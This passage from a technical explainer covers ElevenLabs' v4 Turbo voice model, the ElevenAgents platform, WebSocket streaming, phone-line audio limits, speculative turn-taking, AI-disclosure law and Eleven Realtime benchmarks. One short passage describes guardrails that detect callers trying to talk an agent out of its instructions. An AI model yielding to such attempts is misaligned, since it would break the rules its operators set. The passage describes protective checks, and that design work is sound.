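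The rounding could surprise a developer who moves an agent over from Flash v2.5. If the agent's stability was 0.7, v4 Turbo would round it to 0.5, and raising the setting to 0.8 for a slightly steadier voice would round it to 1.0. No value in between is available, so the developer has to choose whichever of the two sounds better.

Bolna reports these limits, but ElevenLabs doesn't mention them in its overview's entry for v4 Turbo. Bolna reports the same limits for v3 Conversational and attributes them to the models. They could instead come from the interface the two models share, which ElevenLabs calls the Text to Dialogue WebSocket. A developer who doesn't use Bolna can test the speed setting by generating the same sentence at two speeds and comparing the lengths of the recordings.

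Losing the speed setting is probably the most serious of these changes for a phone line. Suppose a clinic's agent reads appointment details to older patients. With Flash v2.5, the developer can slow every reply by the same amount with one setting. With v4 Turbo, the developer would have to rely on the LLM to put a tag such as "[slowly and clearly]" in the right places, and on the speech model to interpret it.

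Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that v4 follows tags and directions more accurately than earlier models. If v4 Turbo does too, developers could have an agent apologise gently in one sentence and then give a reference number in a neutral tone. Flash's numerical settings can't specify a gentle tone. But those settings are more predictable, so a business that has to read a legal notice at the same pace in every call may prefer them.

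A few ElevenLabs voices do not work with v4 Turbo, and Bolna leaves them out of its list of voices for the model. Bolna advises customers who want to keep one of these voices to stay on v3 Conversational or Turbo v2.5. But Turbo v2.5 is a poor choice for a new project because ElevenLabs now lists it as deprecated.

### What a phone line hides

Many phone lines carry audio sampled 8,000 times a second. Digital audio can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so nothing above 4,000 Hz reaches the caller on these lines. Speech contains frequencies well above that, which is one reason a familiar voice sounds duller over the phone.

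A phone line can therefore remove a gain in fidelity completely. 凤凰网科技 reports that Alibaba's July model raised the sampling rate of its output from 24 to 48 kHz, which raised the highest frequency it could produce from 12,000 to 24,000 Hz. Someone listening on good headphones might hear a difference, but a caller on an 8 kHz line would not, because the line carries nothing above 4,000 Hz.

ElevenLabs promises "cleaner, more natural-sounding output" from v4 and v4 Turbo. Over a phone line, callers would not hear any extra crispness in the higher frequencies, and they would lose some of the fine detail that makes a cloned voice resemble the original. They could still benefit if the models produce less distortion at the frequencies the line carries.

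Expressiveness survives much better, because a phone line preserves pauses, pace, emphasis, changes in loudness and the melody of speech. Traditional lines cut off the lowest frequencies, including the basic pitch of most voices, but listeners work out the pitch from the higher tones that accompany it. A caller can therefore hear whether an agent sounds patient or hurried. Whispers and sighs probably lose more, since they are mostly soft, breathy noise.

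Much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies above 4,000 Hz, and the phone line removes those frequencies, which is why people on the phone say "S as in Sam". Even a perfect voice model cannot restore the lost sound, so an agent that reads out booking codes needs to spell them the same way, and the developer has to include those words in the text.

Phone audio could make the difference between v4 and v4 Turbo less or more important. If v4 Turbo saves time by producing less detailed sound, callers may never notice. If it saves time by planning less of the sentence, the intonation will suffer, and callers will hear that as clearly as people listening on other devices. Arena votes don't distinguish between these possibilities, because Artificial Analysis converts all clips to one playback format and does not simulate a phone line. A business running its own comparison can convert the recordings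 to 8 kHz mu-law before playing them to listeners.

None of this applies to agents in apps or web browsers, where speech can keep its full range of frequencies. Some mobile and internet calls also use a higher sampling rate, often 16 kHz, which carries frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. A game studio would therefore benefit more from higher fidelity than a bank with an ordinary phone line would.

### Is the choice between fast and expressive gone?

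Staniszewski and Dabkowski say customers no longer have to choose, both because of the model's speed and emotion and because ElevenLabs optimised v4 Turbo together with its agent platform. Other companies, they say, combine parts from different suppliers.

The argument for switching to v4 Turbo is persuasive for a developer who uses Flash v2.5. By ElevenLabs' figures, v4 Turbo is as fast as Flash, and it adds audio tags and supports nearly three times as many languages. Its quality is unmeasured, but v3 Conversational, which ElevenLabs now describes as "previous generation", beat Flash in about two thirds of comparisons. v4 Turbo would have to be much worse than v3 Conversational, the model it replaces, to sound worse than Flash.

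There is less evidence that v4 Turbo is as good as v4. In its model selection guide, ElevenLabs recommends v4 or Multilingual v2 for quality and v4 Turbo for low latency. At launch, it also charged twice as much for v4 as for v4 Turbo. ElevenLabs would have little reason to make that distinction if the two models sounded the same, although v4 also handles longer texts and multi-speaker scenes, which might justify some of the higher price. A developer whose agent plays the same recorded greeting to every caller can generate it once with v4, since callers won't have to wait for it.

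ElevenLabs' guide still lists Flash v2.5 among its recommendations for voice agents, and suggests v4 Turbo for "the most expressive delivery". Flash remains a reasonable choice for simpler calls. On a phone line that reads out account balances, correct digits and a steady pace matter more than warmth, and Flash can provide both once the developer sets the speed and turns on the conversion of numbers into words.

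## Using Eleven v4 Turbo through the API and in ElevenAgents

Developers can call v4 Turbo through ElevenLabs' API as the voice of their own system, or they can build the whole agent in ElevenAgents, where v4 Turbo is now the default voice. The API gives them more choices, but they then have to handle buffering and interruptions.

### One support call through the API

Suppose the clinic from earlier already has a speech recogniser and an LLM, and wants v4 Turbo to speak the replies. It needs a WebSocket so it can send text while receiving audio. ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech vs Text to Dialogue WebSockets* lists two kinds. Flash uses the older Text to Speech WebSocket, which does not accept any v3 or v4 model. v4 Turbo uses the Text to Dialogue WebSocket, which has a different address and message format, so a developer can't upgrade from Flash just by changing the model's name.

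ElevenLabs' *Stream dialogue in real-time* has a worked example with v4 Turbo. Applied to the clinic, the call goes like this:

1. When the phone rings, the clinic's server opens the connection and specifies the model, `eleven_v4_turbo`, and an audio format. If it leaves out the model, it gets the older v3 Conversational, which is the default in ElevenLabs' *WebSocket*, the technical reference for this connection.
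2. The server's first message registers a voice by its ID. v4 Turbo allows one voice per connection. Voice settings and pronunciation dictionaries have to go in this message too, because ElevenLabs does not accept them later.
3. As the LLM writes "Your appointment is now on Thursday at ten", the server passes the text on in pieces.
4. ElevenLabs returns the speech in chunks, which the server decodes and sends to the phone provider.
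5. At the end of the reply, the server sends a `flush` command. ElevenLabs then speaks any text it was still holding, and the connection stays open for the next reply.
6. When the caller hangs up, the server closes the connection.

ElevenLabs ends the connection after 20 seconds without a message from the server. A caller looking for an insurance card can take longer than that, so the server should send a `keep_alive` message every few seconds while it waits.

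The documentation is less clear about phone formats. Many phone lines carry 8 kHz mu-law audio, which ElevenLabs calls `ulaw_8000`. ElevenLabs lists this format for the older WebSocket, along with `alaw_8000`, the usual equivalent in Europe. The reference for the newer WebSocket explains how format names are built but doesn't list them. *Swift SDK v4*, a page in ElevenLabs' changelog, mentions mu-law and A-law in a note about Text to Dialogue requests, so `ulaw_8000` will probably work for v4 Turbo.

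Uncompressed audio (PCM) is a safe alternative because the reference mentions it for this connection and converting it to mu-law takes little code or time. It also keeps replies separate. Encoders for MP3 and similar formats buffer a little sound, so the very end of one reply can arrive mixed with the start of the next.

An agent that plays a fixed message doesn't need a WebSocket, because the whole text is available in advance. It can use v4 Turbo through an ordinary Text to Speech request instead. In November, ElevenLabs raised the limit for these requests from 10,000 to 100,000 characters, or about 100 minutes of speech.

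### Waiting for enough text

The ElevenLabs server waits until it has about 40 characters and eight words before it starts generating speech, which gives the model some context for its intonation. "Your appointment is now on Thursday at ten" just qualifies, with exactly eight words. If the agent's text is only "One moment, please", the caller would hear nothing without a `flush`.

ElevenLabs' latency figures don't include this wait, which can be longer than the model's own latency. If the LLM writes 20 words a second, the eighth word arrives 350 ms after the first. If v4 Turbo then takes the 150 ms that ElevenLabs claims, the caller hears the first sound about 500 ms after the LLM's first word. At 100 words a second, the wait for text falls to 70 ms.

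The developer can't change the threshold, but can send `flush` early. Flushing after "Thursday at ten is free" would start the speech three words sooner, which saves 150 ms if text arrives at 20 words a second. The model would then speak those words without the context of the text that follows. Since Torgashov and colleagues found that a little more context prevented many errors in their own model, an early flush is best kept for short openings that are complete on their own, such as "Sure" or "Let me check".

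Flash's WebSocket is slower to start by default but easier to adjust. It waits for 120 characters before generating the first chunk of audio, then for another 160, 250 and 290 before later ones. Developers can set each threshold anywhere from 50 to 500 characters, or switch on an automatic mode that controls when generation starts.

Voice-agent platforms may add another buffer on top of this one. Bolna's is controlled by `buffer_size`, which defaults to 250. Values of 100 to 150 give the fastest first word but can sound choppy if ElevenLabs responds slowly, while values of 400 or more give the smoothest speech with the longest delay. Bolna advises raising the value to between 350 and 400 if the audio is choppy.

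Bolna does not give a unit for these numbers. They could be characters, since they fall within the range ElevenLabs allows for Flash. But milliseconds of audio would fit better with Bolna's explanation for choppiness, which is that playback starts before ElevenLabs has produced enough sound. If the unit were characters, even 100 would make about seven seconds of speech, which should outlast most delays.

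The unit matters because a 400 ms wait is tolerable, but an LLM that writes 20 words a second takes over three seconds to produce 400 characters, which may be too long. A Bolna customer can find out which unit applies by timing the same long reply at settings of 100 and 400. Speech should start about 0.3 seconds later at 400 if the unit is milliseconds, or around 2.5 seconds later if it is characters and the LLM writes at that speed.

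### When the caller interrupts

A developer who uses only the API also needs a way to detect when a caller interrupts. LiveKit, whose software connects separate speech components, says the usual approach is to run a detector that checks for speech at all times. If it detects speech while the agent is silent, the system has to determine whether the caller has finished. If the agent is talking, the system has to determine whether the caller wants it to stop or is only murmuring "mm-hm".

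Suppose the agent is reading out directions to the clinic and the caller says, "Actually, could we do Friday?" The server has to stop the LLM, stop sending text to ElevenLabs and clear any audio queued at the phone provider. ElevenLabs may still be generating the rest of the directions, and the documentation for the basic WebSocket lists no command to cancel them. Even `close_socket` closes the connection only after ElevenLabs has generated and sent the remaining audio.

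The server therefore has to discard the old audio as it arrives, or abandon the connection and open another. Opening a new connection adds roughly 50 to 200 ms while the caller is waiting for an answer. Keeping a spare connection open avoids this delay.

ElevenLabs designed a second version of the WebSocket, the *Multi-Context WebSocket*, for this situation. Each reply can have its own context, a separate stream with a label on every chunk of audio. When the caller interrupts, the server closes the old context, ignores any more audio with its label, and starts the next reply in a new context on the same connection. Up to five contexts can be open at once.

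ElevenLabs still sends the rest of a context's audio after a request to close it, so the labels are essential. The order of the steps also matters, because if text from the LLM's old reply reaches a context that is closing, ElevenLabs treats it as an error and shuts the whole connection.

In late November, ElevenLabs' documentation was inconsistent about whether v4 models work with this version. According to the guide to the two kinds of WebSocket, they don't, but according to the API reference, which is newer, they do. The reference is more likely to be right, but a developer should open a test connection before designing an agent around this version.

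After an interruption, the conversation history also needs to show how much the caller heard. Otherwise the LLM may respond as if the caller has the full directions. With the `sync_alignment` setting, ElevenLabs can send each character's start time in the audio. If playback stopped after 2.4 seconds, the server keeps the text up to that point in the history and deletes the rest.

### Fewer calls than with Flash

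v4 Turbo's connections also limit how many callers an account can serve. For Flash, ElevenLabs counts a WebSocket towards the customer's limit only while it is generating audio. For v4 Turbo, an open connection uses up one "dialogue session" the whole time, even when the agent is listening.

The Pro plan allows 70 dialogue sessions, enough for 70 calls if each keeps its connection open, or 35 if each also needs a spare connection for interruptions. It also allows 20 simultaneous Flash generations. By ElevenLabs' rule of thumb, five of those can support about 100 balanced conversations, so 20 would support about 400. A busy phone line could therefore reach the session limit soon after switching from Flash, and ElevenLabs rejects connections above that limit.

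The server could close the connection between replies, but it would then have to reconnect on every turn. Large customers can negotiate a higher limit on the Enterprise plan.

### What ElevenAgents adds

ElevenAgents takes over most of this work. The developer writes instructions for the agent and chooses a voice and an LLM, and the platform handles speech recognition, turn-taking, buffering and interruptions. Soon after releasing v4 Turbo, ElevenLabs made it the default voice model for agents created through the API, replacing the English-only Flash v2. ElevenLabs now also switches a call to v4 Turbo if v3 Conversational fails partway through, so that the caller doesn't hear the voice change abruptly.

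**Language models.** Developers can choose LLMs from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, or connect their own. New agents use Gemini 3.5 Flash unless the developer picks another. Newer options include GPT-6.2 Astra, which ElevenLabs runs at low reasoning effort by default. The choice of LLM can affect the caller's wait more than the choice of voice, especially if the model reasons at length.

**Turn-taking.** The turn eagerness setting controls how soon the agent answers. ElevenLabs recommends Eager mode for customer service and Patient mode for collecting phone numbers or addresses. A clinic could use both in one call, changing to Patient when the agent asks for a date of birth. Another setting makes the agent wait longer when a caller is spelling something out. ElevenLabs' *Conversation flow* also advises turning interruptions off for legal disclaimers and safety instructions.

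If a reply is slow, the agent can fill the silence with a phrase such as "Let me look that up". Developers can supply up to 30 additional phrases, a limit ElevenLabs recently raised from seven, so regular callers don't have to hear the same one each time. In Maslych and colleagues' experiment, such phrases made long waits seem shorter.

**Phone and web channels.** Agents can answer phone calls through Twilio and other carriers, or through a company's existing call-centre software. They can also work on a website, in a mobile app, or over WhatsApp or email. When all lines are busy, the platform can queue up to 400 callers per agent.

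**Knowledge base.** Businesses can upload documents or have ElevenLabs copy pages from their website and keep the copies up to date. The agent searches this material during the call and gives the relevant passages to the LLM. The clinic could store its opening hours and parking directions there instead of in the agent's instructions.

**Guardrails** are automatic checks on the conversation, such as a check for callers trying to talk the agent out of its instructions. A business can add its own rules, which another LLM enforces. When a check stops a reply, the transcript shows the blocked message and the reason. ElevenLabs records whether each check ran in "blocking" or "streaming" mode. The names suggest that a blocking check has to finish before the agent speaks, which would add to the caller's wait, but ElevenLabs gives no figures for either mode.

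**Monitoring.** The platform raises an alert when failed calls, failed tools or triggered guardrails pass a threshold or rise sharply. It can also split live calls between two versions of an agent and compare their response latency, with a 95% interval for the difference. A business could use this to compare v4 Turbo with Flash on its own calls, which would give better evidence than any published latency figure.

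*Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026) announces that ElevenLabs plans to add Memory, a feature that recognises returning customers and recalls what they said in earlier calls. Another planned feature, Routines, will handle work around a call, such as reminding patients of an appointment and offering a cancelled slot to someone on the waiting list.

### Preparing a reply before the caller has finished

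ElevenAgents can also start generating a reply before detecting that the caller has finished. ElevenLabs calls this speculative turn-taking and describes it as starting the LLM's response while the caller is silent. If the caller stays silent, part of the reply is ready when the system detects the end of the turn.

The description dates from v3 Conversational and presents the feature as part of that model. But ElevenLabs put the setting, `speculative_turn`, among an agent's turn-taking options in February 2026, and it starts the LLM's work earlier, so it should also help with v4 Turbo. ElevenLabs has not confirmed this.

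Deepgram, a speech recognition company, documents a similar method in more detail. Its Flux model estimates the probability that the caller has finished speaking, and the developer sets two thresholds. The system sends the transcript to the LLM when the estimate passes the lower threshold and delivers the reply when it passes the higher one. If the caller starts talking again in between, the system cancels the reply and waits for the next pause.

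In the clinic's call, the caller says, "Can I move my appointment to Thursday?" and pauses. The LLM begins, "Thursday at ten is free." Then the caller adds, "Or Friday, if that's easier." The system discards the first reply before playback begins, so the caller never hears it, and starts again with the full request.

The clinic does pay for it, because the LLM has answered twice. The phone company Telnyx estimates that, for Deepgram's model on its own platform, typical settings save 150 to 250 ms and require 50 to 70% more LLM calls. A conversation with ten replies would need 15 to 17 LLM calls instead of ten. Telnyx's *Eager end-of-turn enabled by default for Deepgram Flux STT* (2026) gives a median saving of about 150 ms when the feature triggers, and up to about 350 ms for the slowest 5% of responses.

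Those savings are about as large as the 170 ms a developer would save by replacing v3 Conversational with v4 Turbo, if ElevenLabs' latency claim is right. Developers can combine the two, because those savings come from a shorter wait for the LLM, while v4 Turbo shortens the wait for the voice.

ElevenLabs gives no comparable numbers for its own feature. Its account of the platform's orchestration engine confirms that predicting the end of a turn can lead to several LLM requests with the same conversation history. Many LLM providers charge less for text they have recently processed, so the later requests may cost less than the first. ElevenLabs warns that this discount is harder to get if the agent's instructions include text that changes every turn, such as the current time.

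A wrong guess is more serious when the LLM can act as well as talk. Deepgram gives the example of a caller who says "that's all I need", pauses, and then asks for a person. If the agent uses its hang-up function during the pause, cancelling the reply won't bring the caller back. Nor will it undo a card charge or unsend a message. Deepgram lets developers mark such functions so they run only after the turn is confirmed.

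The clinic's agent can look up free appointments early without harm, but it shouldn't cancel the old appointment early. A developer should test what happens when a caller pauses and then changes the request before switching on speculative turns in ElevenAgents. Having the agent ask for a clear "yes" before any change is a simple safeguard on every platform.

### One supplier or several

Staniszewski and Dabkowski give no measurements to support their claim that optimising v4 Turbo and ElevenAgents together produces faster, more reliable and more expressive agents than combining parts from different vendors.

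The argument is plausible for latency. Twilio's budget leaves 165 ms for hops between services, re-encoding and the journey back to the caller, and a supplier that runs several stages in one place can save some of that time. It can also make the stages work together, for example by using the speech recogniser's estimate of when a turn will end to trigger the LLM. Some parts are available only in ElevenAgents, such as Scribe v3 Live Medical, a speech recogniser for healthcare calls.

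But parts from a single supplier can still work badly together. This autumn ElevenLabs fixed a bug that could make agents with v4 voices say a filler phrase, meant to cover a late reply, right after their greeting. It also fixed a bug in which replies containing only audio tags left the agent's turn open until the call dropped. Any new platform has bugs like these, but joint development is supposed to prevent this kind of mismatch.

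ElevenAgents also depends on other vendors. Most of its LLMs come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and many of its calls arrive through Twilio or another carrier. The LLM takes up the largest share of Twilio's latency budget, and an agent in ElevenAgents has to wait for its LLM too.

A developer who combines separate components can choose the best one for each job and replace it when something better comes out. This has been very useful in 2026, when the top-rated voice changed every few weeks. Separate components also let a company run some of them on its own servers, or keep a second voice provider ready in case the first has an outage. But the company has to maintain the connections between them and work out which supplier is responsible when a call goes wrong.

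Developers can also use v4 Turbo through third-party tools. Bolna offers it alongside other companies' voices, and TanStack, a set of programming libraries for web developers, includes it among its speech models. Twilio (2025) added ElevenLabs voices to its ConversationRelay service a year and a half before v4 Turbo came out.

No known test compares v4 Turbo in ElevenAgents with v4 Turbo in a system built from separate parts. Twilio has published a median latency for ConversationRelay, but ElevenLabs has published no figure for ElevenAgents measured the same way. A fair test would give both systems the same LLM, instructions and voice, and play them the same recorded callers over the phone. It would measure the median and P95 time from the caller's last word to the agent's first audible sound, and count how often each agent interrupted the caller. Until someone runs such a test, the better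 reason to choose ElevenAgents is the work it saves a small team.

### Deployments and sales calls

There is little public evidence of how v4 Turbo performs with real customers. Murphy names Yahoo, the telecoms company KPN and Westgate as users of ElevenAgents and writes that agents with a better grasp of context and culture get better outcomes. But the announcement has no figures for resolved calls, customer satisfaction or cost, and Murphy does not say which voice model the three companies use. The announcement appeared six weeks after v4 Turbo's release, so they may have built their agents with an older model.

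ElevenLabs' Realtime Translation, a product for enterprise customers, translates speech while the person is still talking and uses v4 Turbo by default to speak the result. Developers can choose whether it starts early or waits for more of the sentence, the same trade-off between speed and context that a phone agent has to make. ElevenLabs has published no results for this product either.

Businesses that want to use v4 Turbo for sales calls face legal limits as well. In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act bans most artificial-voice calls made without the recipient's prior consent. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Its regulations require written consent for sales calls, and the message must identify the caller and offer an automated way to opt out. A Supreme Court decision in June 2025 freed lower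 courts to read the Act differently from the Commission, but getting written consent is still safer. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that talk with people to tell them, by the start of the conversation, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule covers support lines as well as sales calls, and the more human a voice sounds, the harder it is to argue that the exception applies. The simplest solution is to put the disclosure in the agent's first sentence and turn interruptions off until that sentence ends.

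## October and November 2026: complete voice agents from ElevenLabs

On 20 October 2026, three weeks after v4 Turbo, ElevenLabs announced two complete voice agents, Eleven Realtime v1 Mini and Eleven Realtime v1 Max. A developer picks one model name instead of a speech recogniser, an LLM and a voice model, then sends in the caller's speech and gets a spoken reply. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) recommends Mini for assistants, teachers and interactive characters, and Max for customer support and other work with several steps. ElevenLabs began a gradual rollout on 19 October and opened both models to every customer on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026).

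ElevenLabs calls these "Speech to Speech" models, which describes only their input and output. Both are cascaded systems. ElevenLabs chooses the recogniser, LLM and voice model in each and tunes them to work together. Developers control the agent's instructions, tools and voice, but they can't pick the LLM.

Developers can select a Realtime model inside ElevenAgents or call it through a separate Realtime API. The API follows OpenAI's format, so a developer with an OpenAI voice agent mainly has to change the address and the model name. The API doesn't include phone channels or a knowledge base, and it rejects uncompressed audio at any rate other than 24,000 samples a second. In November, ElevenLabs also removed A-law from the API's list of formats, so a developer connecting a European phone line would have to convert the audio. ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents*, an overview of the platform, lists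 a third product, Speech Engine, for teams that already have a text chatbot and only want to give it a voice.

### Is v4 Turbo the voice?

ElevenLabs does not name the agents' voice model in the launch post or the October release notes. The release notes list v4 Turbo as the default for Realtime Translation, a separate product.

Two details suggest that Eleven Realtime uses a v4 model. It supports more than 90 languages, as the v4 models do, while the v3 models support just over 70. And in November, ElevenLabs added a "clone strength" slider to Realtime agents, a few weeks after introducing the setting for voice clones trained on v4 models. Since v4 itself is not meant for live conversation, the model is most likely v4 Turbo. But ElevenLabs could be using a special version, or different voice models in Mini and Max, so Eleven Realtime's test results can't be treated as results for v4 Turbo.

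### Cascaded and fused designs

ElevenLabs' *Cascaded vs Fused Models* argues that most businesses should choose a cascaded system, which is what ElevenLabs sells. It gives OpenAI's Realtime model as an example of a fused one and concedes that fused models are better at tone of voice.

The best argument for a fused model is that it can use the caller's tone. Suppose the clinic's agent offers a caller Thursday at ten, and the caller says "that's fine" slowly and without enthusiasm. A receptionist would probably ask whether another day suits them better. A fused model receives the sound of the answer, but the LLM in a basic cascaded system receives only the words, so it would book the appointment.

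A cascaded system can recover some of this. The recogniser can label the caller's mood, and the LLM can prompt the voice model to speak reassuringly or urgently, although a one-word label leaves out most of what a listener hears. The November release notes describe a fix for transcripts containing the word "neutral" in curly brackets, which suggests that ElevenLabs' recogniser can produce such labels.

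Some uses depend on sound that a transcript leaves out. For pronunciation coaching, ElevenLabs suggests a partly fused design, in which the LLM receives features of the sound instead of a transcript. Kim's recommendation of Mini for teachers therefore needs qualifying. Mini could explain French grammar, but if its recogniser turns a badly pronounced word into the correct spelling, its LLM can't detect the mistake.

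The main advantage of a cascaded system is that errors are easier to trace. Say the caller asks for Thursday and the agent books Tuesday. If the transcript reads "Tuesday", the recogniser made the mistake, and the developer can have the agent read dates back. If it reads "Thursday", the LLM made the mistake, and the developer can check its instructions or the booking tool. A fused model gives the developer no such record of how it interpreted the audio. A separate recogniser can transcribe the call, but its transcript may differ from the fused model's interpretation.

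Fused models can produce a transcript of their own replies, which developers can log and search, so ElevenLabs overstates when it writes that such a model has no inspectable layer. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a customer-service test in which a simulated caller follows the conversation by reading the tested model's transcript.

Guardrails are harder to apply to a fused model, because it generates speech directly instead of reading out a finished text. In a cascaded system, a check can examine the reply before the voice model receives it, and block a wrong dosage or remove card numbers and other personal details. With a fused model, a check on the transcript may come too late unless the system holds back the audio, which adds delay.

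The two designs differ less in delay than they used to. ElevenLabs runs its speech models together to avoid network trips between them, and says either design can reach a similar speed.

Finally, ElevenLabs argues that fused models don't reason as well as the best LLMs, and that a cascaded system can adopt a better LLM the week it comes out. In Eleven Realtime, though, only ElevenLabs can change the LLM. Customers who want to choose it themselves have to use the configurable version of ElevenAgents, where they can also pay extra for a faster tier of some LLMs.

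Rivals have also released new voice models. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 in May as the company's first voice model with "GPT-5-class reasoning". In OpenAI's newer GPT-Live-1, a voice model passes difficult reasoning and tool calls to a separate LLM.

### How Eleven Realtime performed

Artificial Analysis tested both Eleven Realtime models. The table shows its early December standings, with launch figures in brackets where they have changed. It includes GPT-Realtime-2, set to high reasoning, as the fused model for comparison, and Google's Gemini 4 Live as a newer rival.

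| Measure | Max | Mini | GPT-Realtime-2 | Gemini 4 Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 98.8% | 75.9% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Average time to first audio | 0.57 s | 0.62 s | 1.14 s | 0.39 s |
| Full-Duplex-Bench | 94.1% | 95.8% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Speech Agent Arena rating | 993 (998) | 984 (988) | 943 | 949 |
| Arena tasks completed | 88.5% (87.1%) | 59.9% (60.3%) | 89.8% | 90.8% |

**Big Bench Audio** consists of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions in 23 synthetic voices. The questions are split equally among four tasks: judging whether an argument is valid, working out whether a walk ends where it began, counting objects, and deciding who is telling the truth. Another AI model compares each spoken answer with the correct one. Questions in three of the tasks have two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get about 38% overall.

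Max got 12 questions wrong and Mini got 241 wrong. The difference probably has little to do with speech, because Max reasons before it answers. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports a similar drop for GPT-Realtime-2, from 96.6% to 71.8%, when it is set to minimal reasoning. The test also suits a cascaded system, since these puzzles don't depend on the speaker's tone.

Kim writes that no model on the leaderboard is both faster and more accurate than Max. That was still narrowly true in early December. Gemini 4 Live started 0.18 seconds sooner than Max but got five more questions wrong out of 1,000. Phonic 1, from another company, got one fewer wrong than Max but started 0.04 seconds later. Few customers would notice either difference in accuracy.

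**Full-Duplex-Bench** tests conversational timing. Artificial Analysis uses part of the original benchmark to check whether a model stays quiet when someone pauses mid-thought, takes its turn when they finish, deals with interruptions, and keeps talking through an "mm-hmm". Both Eleven Realtime models score about as well as GPT-Realtime-2. This supports Kim's claim that a cascaded system can handle these moments as well as a fused one.

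StepAudio 3 Realtime has the highest score here, 98.9%, but takes an average of 8.83 seconds to produce its first audio.

**The Speech Agent Arena** comes closest to a real call. Paid participants carry out the same errand with two anonymous agents, one after the other, and must say which they preferred. Of the 35 errands, 20 need only conversation, such as asking about a swimming pool's Sunday hours, and 15 need tools, such as ordering two pizzas and a side dish for less than $45 including delivery. For the tool errands, AI judges first exclude calls in which the participant strayed from the errand, then check whether the agent made the right final booking or order.

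The ratings use the same Elo scale as the voice arenas, with an older OpenAI model, GPT-Realtime-1.5, fixed at 1,000. Max's 50-point lead over GPT-Realtime-2 means participants should prefer Max in about 57% of comparisons. But Max ranks ninth of the 25 rated models in Artificial Analysis's table. The leader, a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, has 1,078 points and should beat Max in about 62% of comparisons.

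In August, the top entries in Artificial Analysis' *Ranking da Speech Agent Arena*, the Portuguese version of the leaderboard, had margins of error of about 30 points either way. If Eleven Realtime's margins are similar, its drop of four or five points since launch could easily be chance.

Eleven Realtime seems better than ElevenLabs' earlier agents. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the company's default cascaded agent a rating of 937, 56 points below Max's current rating. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the voice. The August announcement lists the agent's parts as Scribe v2 Realtime, GPT-4o Mini and Eleven v3, while Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* lists the July default with the same recogniser but with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash v2.

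Mini's results are the most surprising because participants liked it almost as much as Max, even though it failed about four in ten of the tool errands, the second-worst result of the 25 models. This may be partly because more than half the errands need no tools. Artificial Analysis also noticed in August that the agents people preferred tended to answer quickly and sound natural. A business that judged Mini on a pleasant demonstration call could miss how often it fails at tasks such as making a booking.

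Kim recommends Max for agents that use many tools, but Max scores only slightly higher than Mini on τ-Voice, a harder test that isn't in the launch post. τ-Voice has 278 customer-service cases involving flights, shopping and telecoms, with an LLM playing the customer in a range of accents. A case counts as solved if the company's records end up in the correct state. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis listed Max at 47.6%, Mini at 46.8% and GPT-Realtime-2 at 39.8%. Phonic 1 led with 79.9%.

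These results only partly support ElevenLabs' argument about reasoning. ElevenLabs' cascaded Max beat the fused GPT-Realtime-2 on τ-Voice but completed slightly fewer of the arena tasks. GPT-Live-1, which has a separate LLM, solved 74.5% of the τ-Voice cases in its better version, though that figure comes from a single run.

It is also unclear whether Mini is cheaper than Max. ElevenLabs describes Mini as the faster and cheaper model in its release notes, but in Artificial Analysis's tests Max started speaking sooner, and both cost $4.80 per hour of input audio. Mini has a lower success rate, so a developer should check the current price before choosing it to save money.

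### Why 0.57 seconds and 150 ms measure different things

Max's 0.57 seconds includes the time a whole agent takes to process a spoken question, work out an answer and start saying it. The 150 ms that ElevenLabs claims for v4 Turbo is measured from when the answer already exists as text.

The 420 ms difference between Max's 0.57 seconds and v4 Turbo's 150 ms is not a measure of how long recognition and the LLM take, even if v4 Turbo is Max's voice. The 0.57 seconds is a mean from Artificial Analysis, while the 150 ms is a median from ElevenLabs, and the two tests used different texts and probably different locations. The stages of a cascaded system also overlap, so their separate times needn't add up to the total. Working out how much each stage contributes to Max's delay would require timing every stage in the same calls.

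A caller may also wait longer than 0.57 seconds. Artificial Analysis gives each model a recorded question as an audio file. If the agent can treat the end of the file as the end of the question, it doesn't have to detect whether the speaker has finished, a step that causes much of the delay in a phone call. The phone network would add further delay.

The first sound doesn't have to be the start of the answer. ElevenLabs doesn't explain how Max can reason before it answers and still begin sooner than Mini. Max may run on faster hardware, or it may say a short opening phrase while the LLM is still working. A developer can find out by listening to a few dozen replies and timing both the first sound and the first useful word.

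### Interaction Engine and custom voice models

ElevenLabs previewed Interaction Engine at a summit in New York on 11 November. The system manages turns and interruptions and chooses an LLM for each part of a conversation. In Murphy's example, a cheap model handles the opening questions and a stronger one takes over when the task becomes difficult.

Murphy presents this mainly as a way to save money, but it could also shorten the wait. Twilio allows 375 ms for the LLM's first token. If a small model needed only 200 ms, callers would hear the answers to simple questions 175 ms sooner. Some of that time could be lost at each switch, because the new LLM has to read the conversation so far before it can reply. The system also has to recognise a difficult request early, even when a caller begins with "just a quick question" and goes on to dispute a bill. ElevenLabs has published no latency or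 accuracy figures for Interaction Engine.

Its other plan was to help businesses fine-tune ElevenLabs' voice models, and some open-source LLMs, "in the coming months". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Businesses would supply data from their calls and choose a goal, such as higher customer satisfaction, and ElevenLabs' researchers would help with the training. A pharmacy might want a voice that clearly distinguishes cycloserine, a tuberculosis drug, from cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system. Murphy uses that pair to show why ElevenLabs built a medical speech recogniser, but a patient can also mishear an agent.

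ElevenLabs already offered a narrower kind of fine-tuning. Since 2 November, every customer has been able to train a Professional Voice Clone on v4 or v4 Turbo. A clone strength setting from 0 to 1 controls how closely the clone follows the original recordings, and ElevenLabs recommends 0 for most uses. The planned service would also adapt a model to how a company talks with its customers. ElevenLabs has not said whether the resulting voices would start speaking as quickly as its standard ones.

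Neither Interaction Engine nor the new fine-tuning service is among the main changes in the release notes of 16 and 17 November. ElevenLabs has since added four LLMs to ElevenAgents, two from OpenAI and two from Google, but developers choose among them manually.

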